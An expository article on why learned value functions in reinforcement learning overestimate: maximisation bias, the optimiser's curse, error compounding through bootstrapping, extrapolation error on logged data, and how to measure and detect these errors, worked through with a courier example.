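# Overestimation in Learned Value Functions and How Far It Can Be Bounded

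## What a learned value function predicts and what counts as overestimation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numerical rewards. Almost all of its methods estimate a value function, which predicts how much reward will follow from a situation, or from taking a particular action in it. Engineers use these predictions to choose moves in games and control robots. They also train value functions to predict harm instead of reward, and use them to decide whether an action is safe enough to allow.

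A learned value function is estimated from limited data, so its predictions contain errors. These errors don't cancel out when a program picks the option with the highest prediction, because that option's error tends to be positive. Overestimation is the amount by which an estimated value exceeds the true value of the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that the estimate describes. Its size depends on which true value is used for comparison, and how much harm it does depends on how the estimate is used.

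### States, actions and returns

A courier delivers by electric bike and starts each shift in one of two states, with the battery either charged or low. The courier has two actions, delivering or spending the shift charging. Delivering on a charged battery earns an average reward of 12 points and leaves the battery low. Delivering on a low battery means pedalling slowly, which earns an average of 3 points, and the battery stays low. Charging earns nothing and leaves the battery charged.

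A policy fixes which action to take in each state, or with what probability to take it. The return is the sum of the rewards actually received from some point on, with later rewards weighted down by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

With a discount factor of 0, only the next reward counts, while a factor close to 1 gives distant rewards nearly full weight (Bista, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning*). The courier's discount factor is 0.5, which is lower than most applications use but keeps the sums easy to check by hand. A courier who starts with a charged battery and never recharges earns 12 in the first shift and 3 in every later one, for an average return of 12 + 1.5 + 0.75 + …, or 15.

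That average is a value. The value function $V_\pi(s)$ gives the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and $Q_\pi(s,a)$ gives the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ once and following $\pi$ from then on:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s], \qquad Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[\,G_t \mid S_t = s,\ \text{first } a,\ \text{then } \pi\,]$$

Under the policy of never charging, a charged battery is worth 15 and a low one is worth 6. The action value of charging on a low battery is 7.5, because the courier charges once, gets one good shift, and then goes back to never charging.

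These numbers fit together through the Bellman equation, which splits a value into the next reward and the discounted value of the next state:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R_{t+1} + \gamma V_\pi(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s]$$

For the charged battery this gives 12 + 0.5 × 6 = 15. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that the true value functions are the only solutions of these equations, so anyone who knew all the rewards and transitions could solve for them. A learning program usually does not know the rewards and transitions and has to work from samples.

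### Bootstrapping

One way to learn from samples is to run the policy to the end many times and average the returns. Researchers call this Monte Carlo estimation. It needs complete runs, and because each return adds up many random rewards, the estimates vary a lot from one batch of runs to the next. The common alternative is to adjust the estimate after every step:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

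Here $s'$ is the next state and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets how far the estimate moves. The target, $r + \gamma V(s')$, includes another value estimate, $V(s')$. Training a value estimate towards such a target is called bootstrapping.

Suppose the courier's table holds the correct value of 15 for a charged battery but 10 instead of 6 for a low one. After an average shift, the target for the charged battery is 12 + 0.5 × 10 = 17. With a learning rate of 0.5, the update raises the charged battery's value from 15 to 16. This error of 1 comes from the low-battery entry, whose error of 4 is halved by the discount factor and halved again by the learning rate.

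Q-learning, one of the most widely used algorithms, bootstraps from the largest estimate available in the next state, with the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. Taking that maximum is one reason the estimates come out too high. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that most interesting problems have far too many states to store their values in a table. Programs therefore use a function with adjustable parameters, typically a neural network, and an update for one state also shifts the estimates for others.

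### Two true values

Never charging is a poor policy. The courier does best by charging whenever the battery is low, which makes a charged battery worth 16 and a low one 8. These are the optimal values, $V^*$, and they satisfy a Bellman equation with a maximum over actions in it:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \mathbb{E}[R_{t+1} + \gamma V^*(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s, A_t = a]$$

Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates the two tasks by name: finding $V_\pi$ for a given policy is policy evaluation, and finding $V^*$ is policy optimisation. No policy can do better than the optimal one, so $V_\pi$ never exceeds $V^*$. An estimate can easily land between them:

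- A low battery is worth 8 under the best policy and 6 under the policy of never charging.
- An estimate of 7 is therefore 1 too low against the best policy and 1 too high against the policy followed.

When a program acts on its own estimates, it can easily overestimate what it will earn, even if the estimate is below the best attainable value. Suppose the optimal action values for a low battery are 7 for delivering and 8 for charging, but the courier estimates them at 7.6 and 7.4. Its estimates for a charged battery are exact, so no estimate is off by more than 0.6. But delivering now looks better than charging, so the courier delivers, never charges, and earns 6. Its estimate of 7.6 is below the best attainable 8, but 1.6 more than it will get.

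*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019) quotes a result of Singh and Yee from 1994 that limits the damage. If a policy always takes the action with the highest estimate, then

$$V_\pi(s) \ge V^*(s) - \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{s,a}|\hat Q(s,a) - Q^*(s,a)|$$

For the courier, the bound is 4 times the error, so an error of 0.6 allows a loss of up to 2.4. The actual loss is 2. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is 200 times the error, so even small errors in the estimates allow a very large gap between the best policy and the one in use.

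Published work measures overestimation against either the optimal values or the returns a policy actually earns, so the word alone is ambiguous. *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (2021) uses the optimal values, and derives that if the initial errors average zero, the expected Q-learning estimate stays at or above the optimal value at every later step. *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning* (2022) also uses the best attainable performance, which is an average reward of −0.045 in Blackjack and about 181.35 in Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, at a discount factor of 0.999. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) uses the current policy's average discounted return over 1,000 episodes. Van Hasselt and colleagues use optimal values in their theorem and the trained policies' returns in their experiments on Atari games.

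Since $V_\pi$ never exceeds $V^*$, an estimate's excess over $V_\pi$ is at least as large as its excess over $V^*$. Estimates that do not exceed the optimal value can therefore still overestimate the policy's own value. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a particular system needs to compare its estimates with $V_\pi$ for the policy the system will actually run.

### Errors, average bias and bounds

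Even with the true value settled, "the estimate is about 1 too high" can mean several things. The narrowest meaning is an error at one state and action, $\hat Q(s,a) - Q_\pi(s,a)$. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, define bias this way and report its average and standard deviation over the states and actions that the current policy visits. They argue that the standard deviation matters as much as the average. For example, if the courier's estimates for two states are 19 and 2 and the true values are 15 and 6, the average error is zero even though each estimate is wrong by 4.

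Statisticians use "bias" for a different average, the mean error of the estimate at a fixed state over many hypothetical repetitions of the data collection. Maximisation bias, the upward bias from using the largest of several noisy estimates to estimate the largest true value, is a bias in this sense. A single trained network gives only one draw from the distribution of possible estimates, and it may well overestimate less than average.

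A bound is a different kind of statement altogether. A lower confidence bound is a number $L$, computed from data, that satisfies

$$\Pr(L \le V_\pi(s)) \ge 1 - \delta$$

if its assumptions hold. The probability refers to the gathering of the data: over many repetitions, $L$ would end up above the true value at most a fraction $\delta$ of the time. Zero bias does not provide this. An unbiased estimate with symmetric errors lies above the truth half the time, so as a lower bound it has a failure rate of 50 per cent.

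The step from estimate to bound costs something, and *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* contains a simple example of the price. With rewards between 0 and 1 and an average over $m$ independent runs of the policy, the error is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

plus a small allowance for cutting the runs off at a finite length. For 1,000 runs, a discount factor of 0.9 and $\delta$ = 0.05, this comes to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 10. Subtracting that width (and the allowance) from the average gives a lower bound for one state and action, provided that somebody named them before looking at the data. The runs must also come from the policy under study, a luxury that logged data, a fixed record of past behaviour, often does not offer.

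A bound is valid if it holds at least as often as its stated confidence level, and informative if it is tight enough to change a decision. For example, when rewards cannot be negative, 0 is a valid but uninformative lower bound at any confidence level.

### Optimism added on purpose

Some algorithms deliberately raise their value estimates. A program that always takes the action with the highest estimate may never try a better one, so designers add an exploration bonus. In the version Murphy describes, the bonus is added to the ordinary reward. It starts large and shrinks as the program tries an action more often in a given state. The designer knows the bonus formula and can keep a separate estimate without the bonus for reporting.

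Accidental overestimation has neither of these properties. Van Hasselt and colleagues stress that it arises only after updating, and call it "overoptimism in the face of apparent certainty". It can also hinder the exploration that deliberate optimism is meant to help. A program that mostly tries the actions with the highest estimates keeps returning to those with the largest upward errors, which slows convergence, according to *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning*.

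Overestimation sometimes helps, by luck. The experiments in *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) placed a region with very noisy rewards in a small environment and varied the region's average reward. Ordinary Q-learning, which overestimates, found the optimal policy fastest when the region was worth visiting, but Double Q-learning, a variant designed to remove the overestimation, was fastest when it was not. In both cases, acting on an estimate that was too high led the learner to collect more rewards, which tested the estimate. A learner confined to logged data cannot test its estimates this way, so an inflated one can persist indefinitely.

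### Ranking actions and applying thresholds

Suppose every action value in the courier's table is too high by 5. The same action still has the highest estimate, so the courier's choice doesn't change. Van Hasselt and colleagues make this point about uniform overestimates, and Chen and colleagues conclude from it that a nearly uniform bias can be preferable to a very uneven one with a smaller average. Errors can reverse a ranking only if they differ between actions. In the earlier example, the optimal values of charging and delivering on a low battery differ by 1, but the errors, −0.6 and +0.6, differ by 1.2, which was enough to make the courier choose wrongly.

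Suppose the firm now offers a courier with a low battery a fixed 7 points to hand in the bike and stop. Under the policy of never charging, continuing is worth 6, so the courier should accept. If every estimate is 5 too high, continuing appears to be worth 11, so the courier declines and ends up 1 point worse off on average. This happens even though the inflation doesn't change the ranking of delivering and charging. For this use, the uniform bias that Chen and colleagues would tolerate is a serious fault, unless someone knows its size and subtracts it.

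A ranking of actions can also contain a threshold when a program scores each action by adding the immediate reward to the estimated value of the next state. The remaining value once the task ends is 0 by definition, so an action that ends the task gets an exact score, while the scores of the other actions are inflated. The program will therefore tend to continue for too long.

Safety rules usually set a threshold, such as proceeding only if the predicted probability of a collision is below 1 per cent. The prediction comes from a cost critic, a value function that predicts future harm or constraint violation, and the dangerous error is an underestimate. If a cost critic is half a percentage point too low everywhere, it still ranks manoeuvres correctly from safest to riskiest, but the rule wrongly allows every manoeuvre with a true risk between 1 and 1.5 per cent.

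### Ten equal options

A simple example isolates the effect of choosing. Suppose ten options each have a true value of 0, and somebody tries each one 100 times, independently. Single outcomes scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 10, so each option's average has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n} = 10/\sqrt{100} = 1$. If we pick one option before seeing any results, its average is equally likely to fall above or below 0, and it lies within about 2 of the true value in 95 per cent of repetitions of the experiment.

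There is one state and one step, so discounting and bootstrapping play no part. Every policy is worth 0, so the best possible value and the value of the policy followed are the same, and any estimate above 0 overestimates both. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also uses equal true values, so that the entire expected maximum is bias. The person picks the option with the highest of the ten averages and reports that average as its value. Because all ten options are equally good, the choice does no harm, and only the reported value can be wrong.

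## Why the estimates come out too high

On average, the person reports a value of 1.54 for the chosen option, although all ten options are worth 0. This is too high because the person looks at the results before choosing. The highest average is 0 or less only when all ten are, which happens about once in 1,024 repetitions.

Choosing the option with the highest average after seeing the results also makes the usual lower bound on its value less reliable. For an option chosen in advance, that bound, the average minus 1.96 standard errors, exceeds the true value in 2.5 per cent of repetitions. For the option with the highest average, it does so in 22 per cent, about nine times the stated failure rate.

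### The highest of several estimates

Suppose a program has an estimate $\hat Q(a)$ for each of $m$ actions, and each estimate is correct on average. Whatever the data turn out to be, the highest estimate is at least as large as the estimate for any particular action $a$. The same must hold for the averages over many repetitions, so the expected highest estimate is at least $Q(a)$. This is true of every action, including the best one:

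$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a \hat Q(a)\big] \ge \max_a Q(a)$$

Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. Taking a maximum is convex, so the average of the highest estimate is at least as large as the highest of the average estimates. The two are equal only if a truly best action has the highest estimate in every repetition. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the inequality in *QSIM* to show that the Q-learning target is biased upwards.

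Jensen's inequality gives the direction of the bias but not its size. If the errors are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the excess is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$$

The proof takes a few lines. Write the errors as $\sigma Z_1, \dots, \sigma Z_m$, where each $Z_i$ is a standard normal variable, and pick any $t > 0$. Jensen's inequality applies to the exponential function, and the largest of several positive numbers is no larger than their sum, so

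$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[\max Z_i]} \le \mathbb{E}\big[e^{t\max Z_i}\big] \le \sum_{i=1}^m \mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ_i}\big] = m\,e^{t^2/2}$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives $\mathbb{E}[\max Z_i] \le (\ln m)/t + t/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\ln m}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2 \ln m}$. Li and colleagues state the theorem for independent errors, but the proof never uses independence, so the bound also holds for correlated errors.

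For the ten options the bound is 2.15, compared with an actual excess of 1.54. Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, supply a bound from below for the same kind of problem. If a learner tries each of $k$ equally good actions $N$ times and the rewards are normal and independent, the excess passed back to the preceding state is at least

$$\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\pi \ln 2}}\cdot\frac{\sigma\sqrt{\ln k}}{\sqrt N}$$

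where $\sigma$ is now the scatter of single rewards. Leaving out the discount factor, this comes to 1.03 for the ten options.

Both bounds grow very slowly with the number of options. The expected excess is 1.54 with ten options, 2.51 with 100, and 3.24 with 1,000. More trials reduce the excess, but also slowly. Running four times as many trials of each option halves the standard error and therefore the excess, which falls to 0.77 with ten options.

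When $N$ agents with $|\mathcal A|$ actions each act together, they have $|\mathcal A|^N$ joint actions, so the upper bound on the bias becomes $\sigma\sqrt{2N\ln|\mathcal A|}$, which grows with the square root of the number of agents. For one agent with five actions the bound is 1.8σ, and for ten such agents, who have almost 10 million joint actions, it is 5.7σ. A rising upper bound doesn't prove that the bias rises, but Li and colleagues add that the bound becomes tight for large numbers of independent, normal errors when the true values are equal.

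Their calculation also holds σ fixed as the team grows, which may understate the overestimation. Some team methods compute the value of a joint action by adding up a separate value for each agent. The maximum of that sum is the sum of the agents' separate maxima, so if each agent's errors stay the same size, the overestimation grows in proportion to the number of agents.

### Options that differ in value

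Decision analysts call the same effect the optimiser's curse. The name seems to come from a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler, according to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026). In their basic example, quoted in the forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, an analyst compares three alternatives that are all worth 0. The estimates are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the highest averages 0.85.

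Smith and Winkler then moved the true values apart. Their original figures for this came from a faulty simulation and made the effect look much smaller than it is, so Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, published a new table. It includes these rows:

| Separation between true values | Expected disappointment | Probability of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
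| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

Expected disappointment is the estimate for the chosen option minus that option's true value, averaged over repetitions. It corresponds to comparing a value estimate with $V_\pi$ rather than $V^*$.

At a separation of 2, the analyst picks the best option 92 per cent of the time but still expects 0.21 too much. A good record of choosing well is therefore weak evidence that the estimates themselves are accurate. (Smith and Winkler's remedy is a Bayesian adjustment of the estimates.)

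The bias can also lead to worse choices if some options are noisier or more numerous than others. Döring and colleagues use a small example in which a learner first goes left or right and then picks one of several actions with random rewards. Suppose going left leads to a single action worth 0.2, while going right leads to ten actions worth −1 each. The learner tries every action 100 times, and the rewards have the same scatter of 10 as before. The highest of the ten averages on the right is then expected to be 0.54, so going right tends to look better although it is worse by 1.2. The learner would need far more trials to make this decision reliably, and most of them would go to actions that aren't worth taking.

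### Errors that are not random draws

These calculations treat the errors as random draws. A trained network has one fixed set of errors, and errors for similar actions usually resemble each other. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove a result that applies to any fixed set, wherever the errors come from. Suppose a state has $m \ge 2$ actions that all have the true optimal value $V^*$. Suppose also that the errors add up to zero and that their mean square is $C > 0$. Then

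$$\max_a \hat Q(a) \ge V^* + \sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}$$

To see why, call the square root $b$ and suppose every error were smaller than $b$. At least one error must be negative, so at most $m-1$ are zero or positive, and these add up to less than $(m-1)b$. The negative errors have the same total size, because the errors sum to zero. Their squares add up to the most when only one error is negative, and that total is still less than $(m-1)^2b^2$. The squares of the other errors add up to less than $(m-1)b^2$. The sum of all the squares is therefore less than $m(m-1)b^2 = mC$, which contradicts the assumption that the mean square is $C$.

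The bound shrinks as the number of actions grows, from 0.33 for ten actions to 0.10 for a hundred when $C$ is 1, while the expected excess for independent normal errors rises from 1.54 to 2.51. The two move in opposite directions because the bound describes the arrangement of errors that produces the least overestimation. For ten actions, nine estimates are too high by a third and the remaining one is too low by 3. That one action accounts for nearly all of the squared error. The other actions split the positive error that balances it, so the error on each gets smaller as the number of actions grows. Errors rarely follow this pattern. More typically, each additional action adds another chance of a large positive error, and van Hasselt and colleagues' simulation with normal errors shows the bias of a Q-learning update increasing with the number of actions.

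"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" shows that overestimation can occur without any randomness. In its demonstration, ten actions have the same true value in each state, and that value varies between states. Each action's values are estimated by fitting a polynomial to the exact true values at a few states, with different states left out for each action. The highest of the ten estimates is above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial passes through all of its sample points, which a simpler one can't do, but it strays further from the true values between them, making the overestimation worse. Giving a network more capacity therefore doesn't guarantee that it will avoid the bias, even with perfect training data.

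### How bootstrapping compounds the excess

The ten-option example involves only one choice, but a program that learns by bootstrapping takes a maximum at every update, and each maximum can add to an existing overestimate. Thrun and Schwartz (1993) were the first to analyse this, in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*. They had seen Q-learning fail with various function approximators, in tasks from robot navigation to chess, and wanted to explain failures in cases where the approximator could represent a good value function.

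They assume that each estimate in the next state equals its target value plus an independent error, spread uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. If all $n$ actions there have the same target value, the highest estimate exceeds it on average by

$$c = \varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

The highest of $n$ numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 averages $n/(n+1)$. Stretching the interval to run from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ gives $c = \varepsilon(n-1)/(n+1)$. With five actions and errors of up to 0.15, $c$ is 0.1.

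Q-learning multiplies the next state's value by the discount factor, so the target for the current state is too high by $\gamma c$. If the target values differ between actions, the average excess is between 0 and $\gamma c$. Thrun and Schwartz expect it to be near $\gamma c$ in fine-grained navigation, where many movements lead to almost equally good places, and near 0 in games, where a position usually has few good moves.

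The update stores this excess in the value table or network. When the program later updates the state before, it takes a maximum over values that already include the excess and adds a new one. If every maximisation adds $c$, the total excess $B$ settles where

$$B = \gamma(B + c), \qquad \text{so} \qquad B = \frac{\gamma c}{1-\gamma}$$

For $c = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the steady excess is 9.9, almost a hundred times what a single maximisation adds. The excess grows with distance from the end of the task, from 0.099 one step away to 0.95 at ten steps and 6.3 at a hundred. The steady excess is much smaller at lower discount factors, falling to 0.9 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.1 at the courier's $\gamma = 0.5$.

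This calculation assumes that every maximisation adds the same average excess and that nothing removes it. In a real task, $c$ varies from state to state and is close to 0 wherever one action is clearly best. The figure of 9.9 illustrates the effect of a small but persistent excess and is not a forecast for any particular system.

#### When the program loses its way to the goal

Thrun and Schwartz apply the recursion to a task in which the only reward is 1, for reaching a goal. The correct values fall by a factor of $\gamma$ with each step away from the goal, so a program can reach the goal by always moving to a higher value. A repeated excess of $c$ counteracts this decline. They show that the values still rise towards the goal only if $\gamma \le 1/(1+c)$, and they expect Q-learning to fail for larger discount factors. With $c = 0.1$, the limit on $\gamma$ is about 0.91.

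The limit is also where the steady excess $\gamma c/(1-\gamma)$ reaches 1, the reward for finishing. Above this limit, wandering forever appears worth more than reaching the goal.

A lower discount factor doesn't solve the problem for long tasks. Thrun and Schwartz next suppose that the program has learned the correct values for all but the first step of a path, and ask how accurate the remaining update must be. For a path of $L$ steps the correct values of the first two steps differ by $\gamma^{L-1} - \gamma^L$, and this gap has to be at least $\gamma c$. If the discount factor is low, the goal's reward has almost vanished by the time it reaches the start of the path, and if it is high, neighbouring values are nearly equal. Choosing the most favourable discount factor for each length gives the largest error $\varepsilon$ that learning can tolerate. For five actions, the limits are:

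| Length of path | 10 | 20 | 60 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest tolerable error | 0.06495 | 0.02983 | 0.00943 | 0.00560 | 0.00055 |

A path of 60 steps thus calls for estimates accurate to better than 1 per cent of the goal's reward.

They tested the analysis on a simulated robot with five movements, which earned 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for hitting an obstacle. The most successful of the six function approximators they tried stores past examples and interpolates between them. It worked at moderate discount factors but failed completely at 0.98. In a network with linear output units, the learned values frequently exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no correct value can be above 1.

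Thrun and Schwartz attribute the poor results to overestimation after inspecting the learned values, but the experiment doesn't separate overestimation from the other differences between the six methods. A network with the same kind of hidden units but bounded sigmoidal outputs, rather than linear ones, performed almost as well as the best method. The linear outputs may therefore have determined how far the values could grow once they started to rise.

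Thrun and Schwartz acknowledge that their theory assumes independent, uniform errors and deterministic tasks, and that their robot experiment breaks several of these assumptions. They note that real approximation errors are generally dependent, which changes the amount of overestimation in ways that are hard to work out. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove a theorem that doesn't require independence, but it covers only a single maximisation. They add that bootstrapping also spreads differences in the errors from state to state, so the program learns wrong information about which states are better.

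### When the bias fades

If no error exceeds $\varepsilon$ and the best action's value is more than $2\varepsilon$ above the next best, the bias is exactly zero, because the best action always has the highest estimate. A chess position with one winning move may meet this condition, but a choice between steering angles can't, since neighbouring angles have almost the same value. With normal errors the bias never reaches zero, though in Smith and Winkler's table it falls to 0.07 at a separation of 3 standard deviations.

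The bias also disappears in the long run if the program keeps its values in a table, updates every state-action pair indefinitely, and lowers the learning rate on a suitable schedule, because Q-learning then converges to the optimal values. Döring and colleagues caution that this can take millions of updates to show. Their lower bound on the bias shrinks only with the inverse square root of the number of trials, so reducing the bound to a tenth takes a hundred times as many trials.

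Most practical systems use neural networks instead of tables, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists the lack of global convergence guarantees outside the table-based setting among the field's weaknesses. Thrun and Schwartz argue that a method that stores every example can keep reducing its error as data accumulate, but that an approximator of fixed size will probably keep some error and the overestimation that comes with it.

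Even where Q-learning converges, positive errors may take longer to fade than negative ones. Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, splits the errors of table-based Q-learning into those above and those below the optimal value and derives a separate upper bound for each. Both bounds shrink exponentially, down to a level set by random noise, but the bound on the positive errors can shrink more slowly. The reason is again the maximum, which one inflated estimate can push up even if it belongs to a poor action. Low estimates for other actions can't pull the maximum below the estimate for an optimal action.

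Lee gives an example with one state and two actions. Both actions give no reward and lead back to the same state, so both have a true value of 0. The discount factor is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.05. The program applies 90 per cent of its updates to action A, whose estimate starts at −20, and 10 per cent to action B, whose estimate starts at +1.

B has the higher estimate, so the target for both actions is 0.9 times B's estimate. If the updates follow their average course, A's estimate climbs quickly from −20 towards this target, passes 0 after about 70 steps and then becomes an overestimate itself. By then B's estimate has only fallen from 1 to 0.97, because B is rarely updated and each update moves it towards a target only slightly lower than itself. B's estimate takes almost 1,400 steps to halve.

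The example shows that the asymmetry can occur, but Lee cautions that the general result only compares two upper bounds. It doesn't prove that positive errors fade more slowly in every problem or run, or that Q-learning always overestimates. It also assumes a constant learning rate and independent samples that give every state and action a chance of being updated.

### Actions absent from the logged data

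Logged data often break that last condition, which introduces a different source of error. Suppose the delivery firm has a long log of couriers delivering on charged batteries, delivering on low ones and charging low ones, but never spending a shift charging a full battery. Charging a full battery earns nothing and leaves it charged, so that action is worth at most 0.5 × 16 = 8, compared with 16 for delivering.

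A program now learns from this log by Q-learning, with a table in which every entry starts at 20. It corrects the three entries that the log covers. No update ever touches the entry for charging a full battery, which stays at 20, and the other entries settle around it:

- Charging a low battery appears to be worth 0.5 × 20 = 10, although its optimal value is 8.
- Delivering on a low battery appears to be worth 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 8.
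- Delivering on a charged battery appears to be worth 12 + 0.5 × 10 = 17.

The program therefore charges a full battery at every opportunity, predicting a return of 20 but never earning anything. The estimate for charging a low battery also stays too high, however many examples of it the log contains, because it depends on the entry for charging a full battery, which has no data. If the program could try actions while learning, a single shift spent charging a full battery would produce a target of 0 + 0.5 × 20 = 10 and start to lower that entry.

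*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) proves the general version of this. Q-learning on a fixed log converges to the optimal values of an altered problem, in which any untried action ends the task and gives a reward equal to its initial value in the table. If the courier's table had started at 0, the missing entry would have been too low and done no harm. Missing data can make estimates too high or too low, but a program that takes the maximum tends to pick the ones that are too high.

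A neural network has no untouched entries. It gives a value for any action, extrapolating from the ones it has seen, and Fujimoto and colleagues call the resulting mistake extrapolation error. They name three causes:

- The log may contain nothing similar to the action in question.
- It may contain too few examples of a random outcome, so that the frequencies in the log differ from the real ones.
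- Training gives most weight to the states and actions that are common in the log, which may not be the ones that the new policy would meet.

All three are failures of coverage, the extent to which logged data contain the states and actions that the policy under study would meet.

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, describe how such errors reach the well-covered parts of a problem. Let $\zeta_k(s,a)$ be the size of the error after round $k$ of training, and $\delta_k(s,a)$ the amount by which the new estimate misses its target. Then

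$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma\,\max_{a'}\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\big]$$

Training makes $\delta_k$ small for logged actions, but the maximum on the right covers all actions. A large error for an unlogged action can therefore enter the estimate for a logged one, reduced only by the discount factor, and spread to earlier states in the next round. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which the logged route leads away from the goal. Under ordinary Q-learning, large errors spread from rarely visited squares to frequently visited ones.

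The inequality limits the size of the errors but doesn't determine their sign, so the evidence that the estimates are too high comes from experiments. Kumar and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The policy earned negative returns while its value estimates were large and positive, and adding more expert data didn't close the gap. This problem therefore differs from maximisation bias caused by too few samples, which shrinks as data accumulate.

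Fujimoto and colleagues ran three experiments on Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, each time training a new program on another program's logged experience without letting it act. In the first, the log came from a program that had trained for a million steps with a lot of random variation in its actions, which should have given good coverage. The new program still did much worse than the one that had collected the data, and its value estimates were highly unstable. The third experiment used a million steps from a fully trained expert. The new program soon selected actions that the expert never took, its estimates diverged, and it failed to learn.

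In the second and most informative experiment, two programs used the same algorithm and learned from the same data at the same time, but only one of them chose the actions. That program learned well and had stable value estimates, while the other did much worse in every trial and its estimates diverged. Since neither the algorithm nor the data can explain the difference, Fujimoto and colleagues attribute it to the programs' different starting policies. By their account, the data matched what the acting program tended to do, and whenever that program overestimated an action, it tried the action and the result showed that the estimate was too high.

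*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports similar trouble on Atari games, where a program chooses from a short list of joystick moves. The problem therefore doesn't seem limited to robots of this kind, whose continuous actions no log can cover completely. On the Atari games, existing algorithms trained on the record of a single behaviour policy scored below that policy. The algorithms that did best also had stable value estimates, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since a better policy could also make its values easier to estimate.

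## Measuring the overestimate and reducing it during training

Anyone who can run a policy can check its value estimates against the returns it earns. The check takes four steps:

1. Stop training, so that the policy and the value function stay fixed.
2. Run the policy and record the predicted value $\hat Q(S_t,A_t)$ at every step.
3. After the run, compute the discounted return from every visited state. It is easiest to work backwards from the end, using $G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$.
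4. Subtract each return from the prediction made at the same step, and average the differences.

Each return is random, so the difference between the estimated value and a single return is a poor measure of the error at that state. Over many runs the randomness averages out, and the average difference approaches the average overestimate of the policy's own value. Returns from neighbouring states in the same run share most of their rewards, so 10,000 states from ten runs provide far less information than 10,000 separate runs. Estimates of the average's precision should therefore use the number of runs as the sample size.

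When measuring the overestimate, the policy must also behave as it will in use. Many programs take occasional random actions during training, which usually lowers their returns. If the final policy won't take random actions, a correct estimate of its value will look too high compared with returns from training.

### Start states and runs that stop early

The measured overestimate depends on which states are averaged. In the earlier example, the courier that wrongly prefers delivering on a low battery predicts 16 for a charged battery and 7.6 for a low one, but earns 15 and 6, so it overestimates by 1 and by 1.6. If the firm checks only the predictions made at the start of a run, with a charged battery, it measures an overestimate of 1. If it averages over every state in runs of five shifts, four of which have a low battery, it measures 1.48.

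Published studies differ in which states they average over. Van Hasselt and colleagues use the states that the trained policy visits. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* draws start states from the replay buffer, a store of past experience used for training, and averages the predictions over 10,000 states. A replay buffer contains many states that only earlier versions of the policy reached. For a decision about deployment, the relevant states are those in which someone will rely on the prediction. Reporting the states with the highest predictions separately also helps, because selecting them favours upward errors.

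Many runs stop at a time limit, even though the task could have continued. A state shortly before the limit then gets a return that lacks most of its later rewards, which makes a correct prediction look too high. Suppose every step earns 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, so the true value is always 100. A state 100 steps before the limit gets a measured return of only 63. If no reward is larger than $R_{\max}$ in size, the part missing after $H$ steps is at most

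$$\frac{\gamma^H R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

At a discount factor of 0.99, the rewards missing from a cut-off run amount to less than 1 per cent of the largest possible return for any state at least 459 steps before the cut-off. The simplest remedy is to exclude the last 459 states of each cut-off run from the comparison. In an Atari run of 18,000 frames, with one decision every four frames, that removes about a tenth of the states. Filling in the missing rewards with the value function's own estimate would be a mistake, because the estimate would then be compared partly with itself. If the task itself ends at the limit, the shorter returns are correct and no states need to be removed.

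### Warning signs

Some overestimates can be detected without running the policy, because no true value can exceed $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest single reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Van Hasselt and colleagues clip Atari rewards to between −1 and 1 and use a discount factor of 0.99, so any estimate above 100 in their experiments must be too high.

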